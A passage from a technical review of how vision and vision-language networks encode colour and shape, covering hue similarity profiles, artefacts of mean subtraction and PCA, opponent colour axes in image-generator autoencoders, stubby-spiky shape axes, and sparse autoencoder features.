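| Hue difference | Circle only | Circle plus second wave |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 0 | -0.33 |
| 120° | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| 180° | -1 | -0.33 |

The minimum now lies at 120 degrees. It moves away from 180 degrees once the second pair has more than a quarter as much variance as the first. A network could therefore produce the rise just by learning which hues are alike or occur together, without any opposition between hues. Savietto and colleagues call this pattern "interference" and link it to a limit on how finely a network can distinguish values.

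The two columns also show a weakness of RSA. Their profiles correlate at about 0.89 across all hue differences, even though they differ on which hues are least alike. Correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between the three models are strong evidence of a shared overall layout, but weaker evidence that the models match on opposites.

But the average profile does not rule out Hering's pairs. On the HSV wheel, yellow and blue are 180 degrees apart, while red and green are only 120 degrees apart. If yellow's curve were lowest at blue and red's were lowest at green, averaging by hue difference would blur the two low points together. Uneven spacing has a similar effect. Even if the vectors lay on a perfect circle, a hue's opposite there might be 150 degrees away on the wheel, and its curve would rise again after that point. The curves for individual hues are therefore a better place to look for opponent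 pairs.

### How subtracting the mean creates negative cosines

The sign of a cosine is less informative than its rank, because the sign depends on the mean that the researcher subtracts. In the earlier two-neuron example, the vectors for red, (1, 3), and green, (-1, 3), had a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subtracting their mean, (0, 3), leaves (1, 0) and (-1, 0), which have a cosine of -1. The same happens with any two different vectors, because their mean lies halfway between them. An experiment that measured only red and orange, and subtracted their mean, would also give a cosine of -1, even though the two colours are similar.

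With more colours the effect is weaker. Take N colours whose vectors v₁, v₂ and so on have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, as with one neuron per colour. Their mean m is the sum of the vectors divided by N. The inner product of any of the vectors with m is 1/N, and |m|² is also 1/N. For two different colours i and j, subtracting the mean gives

(vᵢ - m) · (vⱼ - m) = 0 - 1/N - 1/N + 1/N = -1/N.

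The squared length of each new vector is

|vᵢ - m|² = 1 - 2/N + 1/N = 1 - 1/N.

Dividing the first result by the second gives the cosine:

cos = (-1/N) / (1 - 1/N) = -1/(N - 1).

The length of 1 is for convenience, since any other shared length would cancel out. The cosine is -0.5 for three colours, -0.2 for six, and about -0.01 for 100. So if a network had a separate neuron for each of red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, subtracting the mean would give a cosine of -0.2 between red and orange as well as between red and green. A negative cosine alone therefore does not show that a network represents two colours as opposites.

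A related result holds even when the colours are not at right angles. After subtraction, the vectors add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, each colour's cosines with all the others must add up to -1. With 100 hues, every hue has close neighbours with large positive cosines, so it must have negative cosines with some of the hues further away. A negative stretch in a hue profile thus follows from the likeness of neighbouring hues together with the subtraction. (The sum would no longer be exactly -1 if the overall mean also included other patches, such as the white background.)

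Savietto and colleagues' formula subtracts the mean from each vector, but their text describes a slightly different step, removing each vector's component along the mean. The two steps give the same result when the vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, because each vector's component along the mean is then the mean itself.

The choice of colours also affects the cosine between any two of them. On the two-neuron circle, red at 0 degrees and yellow at 60 degrees have a cosine of 0.5. If a researcher studies only red, orange and yellow, and subtracts the mean of those three, the cosine becomes -0.98. The network and the colours are the same, but red and yellow now point in nearly opposite directions because they are measured from the middle of the warm colours and lie at either end.

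Subtracting the mean is still reasonable, since a later layer can cancel a constant shared part with its biases. If every hue has the same inner product with the mean, the least similar pair also stays the least similar, because subtraction lowers every pair's inner product by the same amount. The position of the minimum in the 100-hue profile is therefore better evidence than its sign. For a small set of N colours, researchers could compare the red-green cosine with -1/(N - 1) and with the cosines of other pairs, instead of with zero.

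### Colour categories without captions

People divide hues into categories, and they may find two colours from different categories easier to tell apart than two from the same one. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), de Vries and colleagues looked for such categories in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to sort images of coloured words into four to nine colour classes, each covering a narrow band of HSV hues. They then tested the network on hues from the whole colour wheel, shifted all the bands slightly, and repeated the process many times.

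The new layer had to assign every image to a class, so there would be borders between classes whether or not the network had colour categories. The borders would move along with the bands if the network represented hue evenly, and stay in place if it had categories. Most of them largely stayed in place, at about seven points on the wheel. A separate search, which started from random sets of seven borders and kept the ones the network learned most easily, found nearly the same points, except between green and turquoise.

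Ten people did a similar matching task, and their colour borders largely agreed with the network's. For both, green covered the widest range of hues, while the categories between red and yellow were narrow. A second network, trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, did not develop human-like categories. The training task therefore mattered, although de Vries and colleagues also found that the distribution of colours in ImageNet might explain some of the borders.

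These results suggest a simple explanation for the bunched greens in Savietto and colleagues' experiment. People see a large part of the HSV wheel as green, so equal steps in hue there may be small steps in appearance. A network that represented only how alike colours look would then bunch the greens too. Repeating the experiment with hues evenly spaced in CIELAB would show whether any bunching remained.

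### Comparisons with human judgements

Researchers disagree about which networks arrange colours most like people do. In 2023, *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* reported that colour similarities in leading networks differed strongly from people's judgements in an online survey. Nipun Wickramanayaka and Masafumi Oizumi later compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgements for 93 colours. They found that only CLIP models matched people in fine detail, according to *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026).

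Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used RSA together with a stricter method called Gromov-Wasserstein alignment. RSA assumes that red in one table corresponds to red in the other. The alignment method works without the labels and matches the colours in the way that best preserves their distances. Researchers then count the correct matches. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) used this method to compare people with the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The method could not identify any colour on a perfectly even hue circle, because rotating the circle leaves every distance the same. It succeeds only if the distances in both systems have the same irregularities.

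Ehab and colleagues studied much smaller differences. The colours that people can hardly tell from a given colour form a rough ellipse around it on a colour chart. The researchers chose 18 reference colours at several levels of vividness and drew the ellipses using CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. For each reference colour, they sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 outside it. Then, for each of more than 50 vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector), they picked the 250 samples whose vectors were closest to the reference colour's. Their score compares these samples with the 250 from inside the ellipse. It is the number of colours in both sets divided by the number in either, so perfect agreement would give 1.

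The best encoder, AIM-v2, scored only about 0.22, and the researchers concluded that encoders do not develop human-like thresholds. But a random choice of 250 samples would include about 125 from inside the ellipse and score 125/375, or 0.33, whereas a score of 0.22 corresponds to only about 90 from inside it. It would be strange if every encoder did worse than chance, particularly since the researchers also found that similarity often fell off in the same directions as the human ellipses. The scores may therefore reflect a step missing from the published procedure, and their absolute size is not good evidence of a mismatch with human thresholds. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, which used linear probes instead of cosines, reports that several networks had human-like thresholds in at least one respect, the difference between sensitivity to hue and sensitivity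 to chroma.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, July 2026) used RSA to compare each of eleven vision transformers with a model of how people name colours. The naming model is based on a survey of 2,496 people and lets a colour belong partly to several of 86 categories. Igali and Shamoi showed the networks 330 Munsell colours, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres.

Colours with similar names also tend to look alike, so a network could match the naming model just by representing how colours look. To correct for this, Igali and Shamoi calculated a partial correlation:

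p = (r₁ - r₂r₃) / √((1 - r₂²)(1 - r₃²)).

Here r₁ is the correlation between the network and the naming model, r₂ the correlation between the network and CIEDE2000 distances, and r₃ the correlation between the naming model and those distances. If r₁ is 0.6 and the other two are 0.7, p is only 0.22, so most of the apparent match between the network and the naming model is explained by how similar the colours look.

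The best networks were two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images and receive no text. On the spheres, the larger one had a correlation of 0.67 with the naming model, and 0.47 after the correction. The best scores among the other nine networks were 0.58 before the correction and 0.28 after it, and one caption-trained network fell to -0.03 after the correction. In the caption-trained networks, agreement with the naming model was high in the earliest layers and declined steadily towards the output.

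| Study | Human yardstick | Closest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Wickramanayaka and Oizumi | Similarity judgements for 93 colours | CLIP models |
| Ehab and colleagues | Barely visible differences around 18 colours | AIM-v2, then mostly networks trained without labels |
| Igali and Shamoi | Graded names for 330 colours | Masked autoencoders |

These rankings need not conflict, because a network could place red, yellow and blue at the right distances from one another while distinguishing poorly between similar shades of blue. The choice of images also matters, since the smaller CLIP model's agreement with the naming model rose from 0.40 on flat patches to 0.56 on spheres. All three measures are based on likeness or naming, and none of the studies asked people which colours were opposites, so a network could match people on all three whether or not it had an opponent code.

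### Seen colour and typical colour

A network's vector for a photograph of a banana can indicate yellow because the pixels are yellow, or because bananas usually are. To separate these two causes, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours, then turned the photographs grey and evened out their brightness. They trained linear probes to predict the typical colour from the activations of five vision encoders. They tested each probe only on kinds of object it had not been trained on, so it could not rely on memorising that bananas are yellow.

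At the best layer of each encoder, the probes were right for 40% to 44% of objects, compared with 14% for always answering "white", the most common colour. Accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher when the images kept their original colours, so most of what a probe normally picks up is visible colour. As a check, Chen and colleagues used photographs in which someone had recoloured an object, such as a blue strawberry. After these photographs were turned grey, the probes could no longer recover the new colour but could still recover the typical one.

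The typical colour was partly tied to the object's identity. In the later layers of four of the encoders, the colour probe's prediction matched the typical colour of the object identified by a second probe about 55% to 65% of the time. The remaining predictions may come from features that objects of one colour share. Many green things are leafy, for example, so a probe trained on ferns could predict green for an unfamiliar plant from its texture alone.

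A network's vectors for a black-and-white lemon and a black-and-white daffodil can be similar partly because both objects are usually yellow, although neither image contains any yellow. The network is then grouping the images by association rather than by visible likeness or contrast. Researchers should account for this when they measure colour, because a centroid for red averaged from photographs of strawberries and fire engines combines the red in the photographs with the red typical of those objects. A centroid averaged from plain red squares mostly avoids this problem.

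An object's typical colour can also override the colour shown in a photograph. Chen and colleagues showed the grey photographs to three vision-language models and asked what colour each object was. The correct answer was always grey, but the models gave it for only 15% to 23% of the objects.

### Whether language training causes the categories

Savietto and colleagues suggest in one passage that the language model's separate words distort the hue circle and bunch the greens together, but their conclusion leaves the cause open. All three of their models were trained with text, so the experiment has no comparison without language. Two other studies show that language is not necessary for human-like colour categories. De Vries and colleagues' network learned from photographs and 1,000 object labels, with no sentences or colour naming, and still treated green as the widest category. Igali and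 Shamoi's masked autoencoders did not even have object labels, yet they agreed best with a model built from human colour names.

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, asked several vision-language models to name 957 colour samples, 100 times each. In every model, "green" covered the widest range of hues, while "yellow" and "orange" covered narrow ones. They also found that the choice of language model influenced the names independently of the vision network. This does not show that language changed the distances between colours, because models can give the same vectors different names.

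Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, measured how well each layer of 21 networks distinguished neighbouring hues. Some of the networks were trained only on images and others on images and text. In the first layer, both kinds had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, which are extremes of the RGB scheme. Many of the neurons studied by Harris and colleagues also preferred extremes of the RGB scheme. Networks trained with text agreed more with one another about the categories, and their colour representations changed more gradually from layer to layer. Training with text amplified small distinctions already present in the image-only networks, but did not add new ones.

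The idea that language amplifies the categories fits the other evidence better than the idea that it creates them. It would also explain how CLIP could come closest to people's similarity judgements even though networks trained without text have categories too. But the networks in most of these comparisons differ in their training images as well as in whether they were trained on text, so some of the effect could come from the images.

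Language training has a clearer effect on which part of a scene a network's colour information describes. Igali and Shamoi trained probes to name the colour of the main object in a photograph and the colour of its background. For the caption-trained networks, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background, while for masked autoencoders the gap was at most two points. A plausible reason is that captions often mention the colour of the main object but rarely that of the background.

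## Main axes of variation for colour and for shape

A table of distances between many colours is hard to read, so researchers often summarise a layer by the few directions along which its vectors vary most. The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA), and many reports of opponent colours in networks are based on it. But PCA gives every axis two opposite ends, whether or not the network represents anything as opposites.

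### Why every component has two ends

Suppose a researcher has n activation vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, one for each colour. PCA subtracts their mean m, then finds the direction u, of length 1, that has the largest variance:

variance(u) = (1/n) Σ (u · (xᵢ - m))².

This direction is the first principal component, and u · (xᵢ - m) is the score of colour i on it. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

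Subtracting the mean affects PCA much as it affects cosines. The scores on each component add up to zero, so every component has a positive and a negative end, and researchers usually name the component after what they find at the two ends. Which end is positive is arbitrary, because the data have the same variance along u and -u.

For example, a neuron might output 0 for grey and 1, 2 and 3 for increasingly vivid reds. Subtracting the mean gives scores of -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so grey appears to be the opposite of vivid red, although the neuron only measures an amount of redness. Red and orange can likewise appear to be opposites in a network with one neuron each for red, orange and green, even though it treats all three colours alike. Every direction whose weights add up to zero has the same variance in that network, so the first component could be (0.71, -0.71, 0), which puts red at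 one end, orange at the other and green at zero.

The hue circle has a similar problem. If a layer represents hue h as (cos h, sin h) and the hues are evenly spaced, the variance in the direction at angle t is the average of cos²(h - t), which is 0.5 for every t. PCA can find the plane of the circle but has no reason to choose a red-green axis over any other. The software still returns two axes, and tiny irregularities in the data decide which ones. (Karkada and colleagues' theory, in which components come in pairs of waves, predicts ties of this kind.)

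A small change in the test colours can break the tie. If a set of twelve evenly spaced hues gains a second copy of orange and of the blue directly opposite it, the variance along the line between them rises to 8/14, or 0.57, and the variance perpendicular to that line falls to 6/14, or 0.43. The first component then runs exactly from orange to blue, although the network has not changed.

An axis is more convincing if it stays the same when the researcher changes the test colours, or if the network's neurons or channels line up with it, because PCA does not affect them.

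### Flat colours in Stable Diffusion

The clearest reports of opponent axes come from image generators. Models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX operate mostly on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder network turns the pixels into a small grid of vectors, and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Together they form an autoencoder, which is trained mainly to reproduce the original picture. In Stable Diffusion, the grid has 64 by 64 positions, each with four numbers, or channels.

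In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) gave this encoder 300 single-colour images. The colours combined 12 hues, 6 saturations and 5 intensities from the HSV scheme. They averaged each grid over its positions to get four numbers per colour, then applied PCA.

The first component explained 55% of the variance and correlated with intensity, but only at 0.72. The next two explained 32% and 13%, and the hues formed a loop in their plane. Arias and colleagues describe these two as opponent axes, one from green to magenta and the other from blue to orange. They call the first axis cyan-magenta in one passage, so the names are only approximate. Neither axis matches one of Hering's pairs, but Harris and colleagues also found that the main opposition in their small networks was between green and magenta.

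The unequal variances of 32% and 13% suggest that the encoder represents some colour differences more strongly than others. In raw RGB values, the two variances would be equal for the same 300 colours. Rotating every hue by 120 degrees only swaps the red, green and blue values, so it leaves a set of twelve evenly spaced hues unchanged. The ellipse describing their variance must then also be unchanged by a third of a turn, which is only possible if it is a circle, with equal variance in every hue direction. In the encoder's representation, the variance is greater along the line from green to magenta.

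But an encoder that only preserved how different colours look would also stretch the circle, because equal steps in HSV do not look equal, so the stretching doesn't show that the encoder represents green and magenta as opposites. The encoder's channels don't align closely with the two axes either. The green-magenta component has absolute weights of 0.76 on channel 3 and 0.57 on channel 4, and the blue-orange component has 0.59 and 0.80. The components are therefore rotated about 37 degrees from the channels, where 45 degrees would be an even mixture. The loop of hues holds up despite the objection to PCA, but the two named axes are mostly a convenient way to describe it.

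Channel 4 also carries information about shape. Arias and colleagues made 80 grey images of simple geometric patterns, set some channels to zero, and measured how much of each image's structure the decoder could still recover. They measured this with SSIM, an image similarity score, scaled so that the full code scores 100% and an empty code 0%.

| Channels kept | Structure recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
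| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 90% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 71% |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 98% |

Since the images were grey, channel 4 must respond to more than blue and orange. The other three channels recovered 90% without it, so most of its information about shape is also available in them. The percentages also cover a narrow range, because the full code had an SSIM of only 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for the empty code. Channel 3 alone had a lower mean squared error than the full code. The finding that colour and shape share a channel is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

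### Steering colour in FLUX

Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, ran a similar test on FLUX.1's autoencoder, using 400 flat colours. Three components held 100% of the variance. One ran from dark to light, while hue formed a circle in the plane of the other two, with more saturated colours further from the centre. The arrangement resembled the double cone that describes how people experience colour. The researchers found a similar organisation in the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image.

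A flat colour is only three numbers, so a linear encoder could not spread images of flat colours over more than three dimensions. Finding three dimensions is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but it does show that the encoder hardly bends the loop of hues. The encoder therefore lacks the extra pair of waves that could explain why similarity rose again before hues were 180 degrees apart in the vision-language models that Savietto and colleagues measured.

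Pach and colleagues used this layout to change the colours of generated pictures. They encoded plain images of red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, plus black and white, and used the results as reference points. Any other hue lies at an angle between two neighbouring reference hues. Lightness is the position along the line from black to white, and saturation is the distance from that line. FLUX builds a picture in steps, starting from random noise. At step 9 of 50, they moved the picture's vectors towards the target colour, then let the model finish the picture.

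On a standard test of whether objects have the requested colour, accuracy rose from 9% to 72% even though the prompt didn't mention a colour. Naming the colour in the prompt gave 79%. On a stricter test with 51 colours, steering only the object missed the target hue by an average of 14 degrees, while prompting missed it by 30.

The objection about opposites only weakly affects this method, which does not depend on a red-green axis or any other particular axis. Rotating the two hue components by any angle would leave the landmarks in the same positions relative to each other. Steering shows that the decoder uses the hue circle, which supports a similarity structure, and hues are opposites only in the sense that they lie across the circle's centre from each other.

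Subtracting the mean only partly explains that centre. FLUX also starts each picture from noise centred on zero, which corresponds roughly to mid-grey, and the vectors move outwards as colours form. The model has to move a patch one way from grey to make it red, and roughly the opposite way to make it cyan. Grey is therefore a natural zero, as in an opponent code, but here every hue has a counterpart across the circle and no pair has a special status.

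### Colour in photographs

Flat patches show where colours lie but not how the encoder handles them together with edges and textures. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used natural images to examine the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and FLUX.2. These five autoencoders have between 4 and 32 channels.

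The researchers approximated each encoder with the table of weights that best predicted its output from a million small patches of photographs. They then calculated which pixel patterns produced the largest response for their size. In all five encoders, the leading patterns included light-dark patterns and two kinds of colour pattern, each varying between opponent colours.

The objection to principal components also applies to these patterns, called singular vectors. A pattern and its negative produce equally large responses, so any colour pattern measured from grey will have an opposite. The agreement between five encoders is more informative, but it depends on how well the tables of weights describe the encoders. When the researchers replaced each encoder with its approximation and kept the real decoder, the approximation explained 68% of the original response for FLUX, 23% for SDXL and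 none for Stable Diffusion 3. With larger images, it explained 58% to 74% and the patterns looked similar, so the general result does not depend on the poor fits.

In another test, Santamaria and colleagues added the same number to one channel at every position and decoded the result. Small changes shifted only the colours, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. If a small increase makes the picture greener, a smooth decoder will generally make it less green after a small decrease, so opposite ends are again unavoidable. Changing most channels shifted the picture towards a mixture of colours, and several channels had nearly the same effect.

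Networks trained with only three channels were the exception, with one channel controlling brightness and the other two controlling opponent colours. This result did not rely on PCA, so it is a better answer to the objection than any result from flat patches. However, the evidence consists of decoded pictures rather than measured angles.

The opponent channels probably come from the way natural colours vary. Image generators usually use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds separate noise to each channel during training. Earlier work cited by Santamaria and colleagues found that this noise tends to line up the channels with the principal components of the data. For natural scenes, those components are brightness and two comparisons between cone responses, as Belsten and colleagues also found. The VAE would then learn opponent channels because they separate the main ways in which colours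 vary, without having to encode the fact that a patch can't be both red and green. But plain autoencoders, which lack this noise, also developed opponent channels, and the theory does not explain why.

Santamaria and colleagues also built a steering method that produced the correct shade for 81% of requests for named web colours on FLUX, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. This result is weak evidence about which axes the network uses. They measured each channel's effect in CIELAB, which already has a green-red axis and a blue-yellow axis. A rotated pair of axes would cover the same plane, so it could reach the same colours.

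### From stubby to spiky

The best-known axis for shape also comes from PCA. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) showed 51 objects, each from 24 angles, to the classifier AlexNet and calculated the principal components of the activations in one of its last layers. The first component ran roughly from stubby objects to spiky ones, and the second from animate to inanimate.

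They used these components to describe cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. The cells fell into four groups, one for each quarter of the plane, and the group for spiky, inanimate things included the cells that responded to helicopters and chairs. Individual cells responded more strongly to objects further along the cell's preferred direction. An opponent code would produce this pattern, but so would a cell that only measured how spiky an object is.

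The usual measure of spikiness, like the scale from pointed to round, has no zero in the middle. Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025), in *Mapping object space dimensions*, give it as

aspect ratio = P² / (4πA),

where P is the length of the outline and A is the area inside it. A circle scores 1, which is the minimum, and there is no maximum. A square scores 1.27. Stubby is therefore the low end of a scale rather than the negative of spiky, and the zero on Bao and colleagues' component is only the average of the objects they chose. The measure also combines different kinds of shape. A regular five-pointed star scores 3.74, and a plain bar ten times as long as it is wide scores 3.85, although only one of them has spikes.

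The components depended partly on the images. When Bao and colleagues rebuilt the space from another set of 1,593 images, with an adjustment called an affine transform, the second component ran from curved to straight-edged shapes and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate things. The stubby-spiky component was more stable. The researchers also found silhouettes that fell strongly into each of the four quarters of the space, so AlexNet's stubby-spiky axis can't depend entirely on details inside the outline.

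The correlation between shape and category in the original images is a harder problem. All the faces were stubby and most of the bodies were spiky, so a component that separated faces from bodies would look like a shape axis even if the network had learned nothing general about spikiness.

In 2023, Yargholi and Op de Beeck made a set of 52 images to separate the effects of category and aspect ratio. The set had 13 faces, 13 bodies, 13 manufactured objects and 13 natural ones, and each group had six stubby examples, six spiky ones and one in between. Brain scans of people viewing the images showed strong effects of category and animacy in object areas but only limited effects of aspect ratio. Xu and Chun (2025), in *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices*, also note that the human brain had not shown the pattern found in monkeys, and they built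 a matched set of stubby and spiky objects to investigate.

Kidder and colleagues suspected that slow brain scans were missing a brief signal. They showed the 52 images to 20 people at five per second while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Aspect ratio did affect the signal, but earlier, more briefly and more weakly than category and animacy. When they repeated the test with silhouettes of the same objects, aspect ratio became the dominant dimension.

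The objects and their outlines were the same in both tests, so removing the inner details was enough to change the main axis. The change is unsurprising because a silhouette contains little except shape, but it means that a claim about "the main axis of object space" is incomplete without a description of the images. The choice of two components can also be disputed. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* (2023) used a 25-dimensional map of the monkey cortex and found gaps that the four groups of cells could not explain.

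None of these brain studies directly tests whether stubby versus spiky is the main axis in AlexNet. But the mixture of shape and category affects the network's components as well as the monkey's cells, because Bao and colleagues calculated the components from the same objects. Applying PCA to AlexNet's responses to the 52 balanced images would show whether the axis remains.

### Whether networks respond to overall shape

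A stubby-spiky axis would also not show that a network recognises whole shapes. Moving the legs of a horse silhouette to its back would hardly change the length of the outline or the area, so the aspect ratio would stay about the same, but people would find the animal much harder to recognise. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested networks' sensitivity to such changes with animal silhouettes altered to keep the local features but disrupt their arrangement. They concluded that the networks did not capture the arrangement as people do.

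A much larger comparison appeared in the journal iScience in September 2026. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the image with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but destroyed the overall outline.

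No network matched the human pattern across all these conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette could identify the object. Networks trained on images and text were generally more like people than other networks were, but not when the test disturbed or isolated the overall shape.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the animals and objects easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grille" or "chain mail", which fit the grid of crosses. Local pattern therefore outweighed the outline in the networks' choice of label, but the networks may still have registered the outline. For example, a layer's vectors could contain a direction for cat-shaped outlines that the final classifier gave little weight.

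Researchers have disagreed for years about whether networks rely mainly on texture. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that convolutional networks without feedback will keep preferring texture whatever images they learn from. According to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, a 2025 paper re-examined the experiment behind much of the belief that networks prefer texture. That experiment used images whose shape suggested one object and whose texture suggested another. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that vision models also differ in how they process whole shapes.

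A change of design can make some networks more sensitive to whole shapes. The Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans do?* (2026) describes a study in which combining small parts into larger ones over several stages was the critical factor in making networks for three-dimensional objects behave more like people.

These tests affect how to interpret a shape axis. A network that relies on local features may place a spider near a helicopter because both images contain many thin lines, without representing either outline as a whole. Labelling that axis "spiky" would then describe the objects' edges better than their shapes.

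### Why shape axes depend more on the images

People with normal vision have three types of cone, so three numbers are enough to specify a colour for them. RGB, HSL and CIELAB arrange colours differently, but researchers can convert between them. If two studies find different colour axes, researchers can test both networks on the same colours to find out whether the difference comes from the networks or from the colour samples.

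Shape has no such common set of coordinates. One method describes an outline as a sum of waves, with slow waves for the overall form and fast ones for small bumps. Using this method, Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) report in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* that people are much more sensitive to the slow waves than networks are. An exact description of an outline can require any number of waves, and it still leaves out inner contours and shading, which also carry information about an object's form (*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, 2026).

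The number of components reflects this difference. Three components accounted for over 99% of the variance for flat colours in Stable Diffusion, whereas Bao and colleagues needed 50 to reach 85% for objects in AlexNet. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the object photographs varied in texture, viewpoint and category as well as shape, while the colour images varied only in colour. Plain silhouettes would need fewer components, but the number would depend on which silhouettes the researcher drew.

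Shapes can vary in many ways, and the choice of objects largely determines which variation becomes the first principal component. Suppose a layer has one neuron for how elongated an object is and another for how curved its edges are. If their responses to a set of objects are uncorrelated, and the elongation neuron's responses have twice the standard deviation of the curvature neuron's, elongation has four times the variance and becomes the first component. A set with more balls and bricks and fewer spiders could reverse the order without any change to the network.

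The choice of colours can also distort the result, as the extra copies of orange and blue did. But a researcher can reduce that problem by spacing hues evenly in CIELAB, repeating the test in HSV, and checking which axes appear in both. Researchers have not agreed on a way to space shapes evenly, so they have no equally neutral set of shapes for testing whether the network's own main axis runs from stubby to spiky or from curved to straight.

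## What sparse autoencoders find

Principal component analysis gives every axis two ends, whether or not the network represents any opposites. Sparse autoencoders have roughly the reverse bias, because they describe each activation vector with features that can be absent or present but never negative. They therefore split an axis with two ends into two features. They can also make colours appear mutually exclusive when the network's own vectors for those colours overlap.

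### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a frozen one. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the common version for vision transformers. Given the activation vector x of one image patch, it computes

h = W_enc (x - b_dec) + b_enc

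f = ReLU(h)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder, W_enc, takes the inner product of the shifted vector with one direction per feature, and the constants in b_enc raise or lower the results. ReLU then turns these into the features' activations, f. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to rebuild the vector. Researchers usually treat this decoder direction as the feature's concept vector.

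Training reduces the loss

|x - x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures the error, and the second, the sparsity penalty, increases with total activity, as in Belsten and colleagues' sparse coding of natural colours. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for vectors with 768 entries, so the autoencoder has far more directions than it needs for any one patch.

Training doesn't label an autoencoder's features, so researchers name each one by looking at the patches that activate it. These names can be wrong. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2 that responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet examples that activated it most strongly were lamps.

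Other sparse autoencoders replace the ReLU step. JumpReLU leaves an activation unchanged if it reaches a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each amount to a single step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding. Full sparse coding repeats the step until it finds the best activations for each input, while a sparse autoencoder performs it only once.

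### One axis, two features

Suppose a layer has a signed red-green axis, with red at d and green at -d. A feature with direction d can rebuild red, but rebuilding green would require a negative activation, which the autoencoder doesn't allow. It therefore needs a second feature with direction -d. The two features are never active together. Their decoder directions, which have a cosine similarity of -1, would show that they belong to one axis, but a list of feature names would not.

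But a pair of opposite features does not prove that there is a signed axis. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out which codes minimise the training loss, including the best code for a single quantity. Activations measure distance from the constant b_dec, and the penalty adds up those distances, so when λ is very small the best constant is the median of the data. If more than half of the patches share the lowest value, the median is that value and one feature is enough. If the median lies inside the range, the best code has two features pointing in opposite directions from it.

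For example, a layer might record only the amount of red in a patch, with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally common. With the constant at 0, the autoencoder needs one feature, whose average activation is 2. With the constant at 2, it needs one feature for "redder than 2" and another for "less red than 2", but their activations add up to an average of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5, or 1.2. The loss is therefore lower with the opposite pair, even though an amount of red can't be negative. If 60% of the patches contained no red, the autoencoder would learn one feature instead. Lightness seems a likely candidate for an opposite pair, because most photographs are not mostly black.

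This also means the autoencoder can't find the zero of a genuine axis. If the training images contained more red than green, the median would shift towards red, and the "green" feature would start to respond to greys.

The evidence for such pairs in trained networks comes from language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that features active on a large share of inputs tend to form pairs of near opposites in both GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear when researchers allow negative activations.

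Opposites can also come from the constant that the decoder adds to every image. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained four one-pass designs directly on images of handwritten digits in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. All four learned a feature that closely resembled the negative of the constant. This feature presumably cancels the constant, so it is the opposite of something in the autoencoder rather than of any shape.

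### Why a hue circle breaks into patches

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle of hues, with hue h at (cos h, sin h), using only two features if the decoder's constant term is (-1, -1). The features' activations are cos h + 1 and sin h + 1, which are never negative. Both features are active for almost every hue, and together they serve as coordinates. But their average total activation is 2, which incurs a large sparsity penalty.

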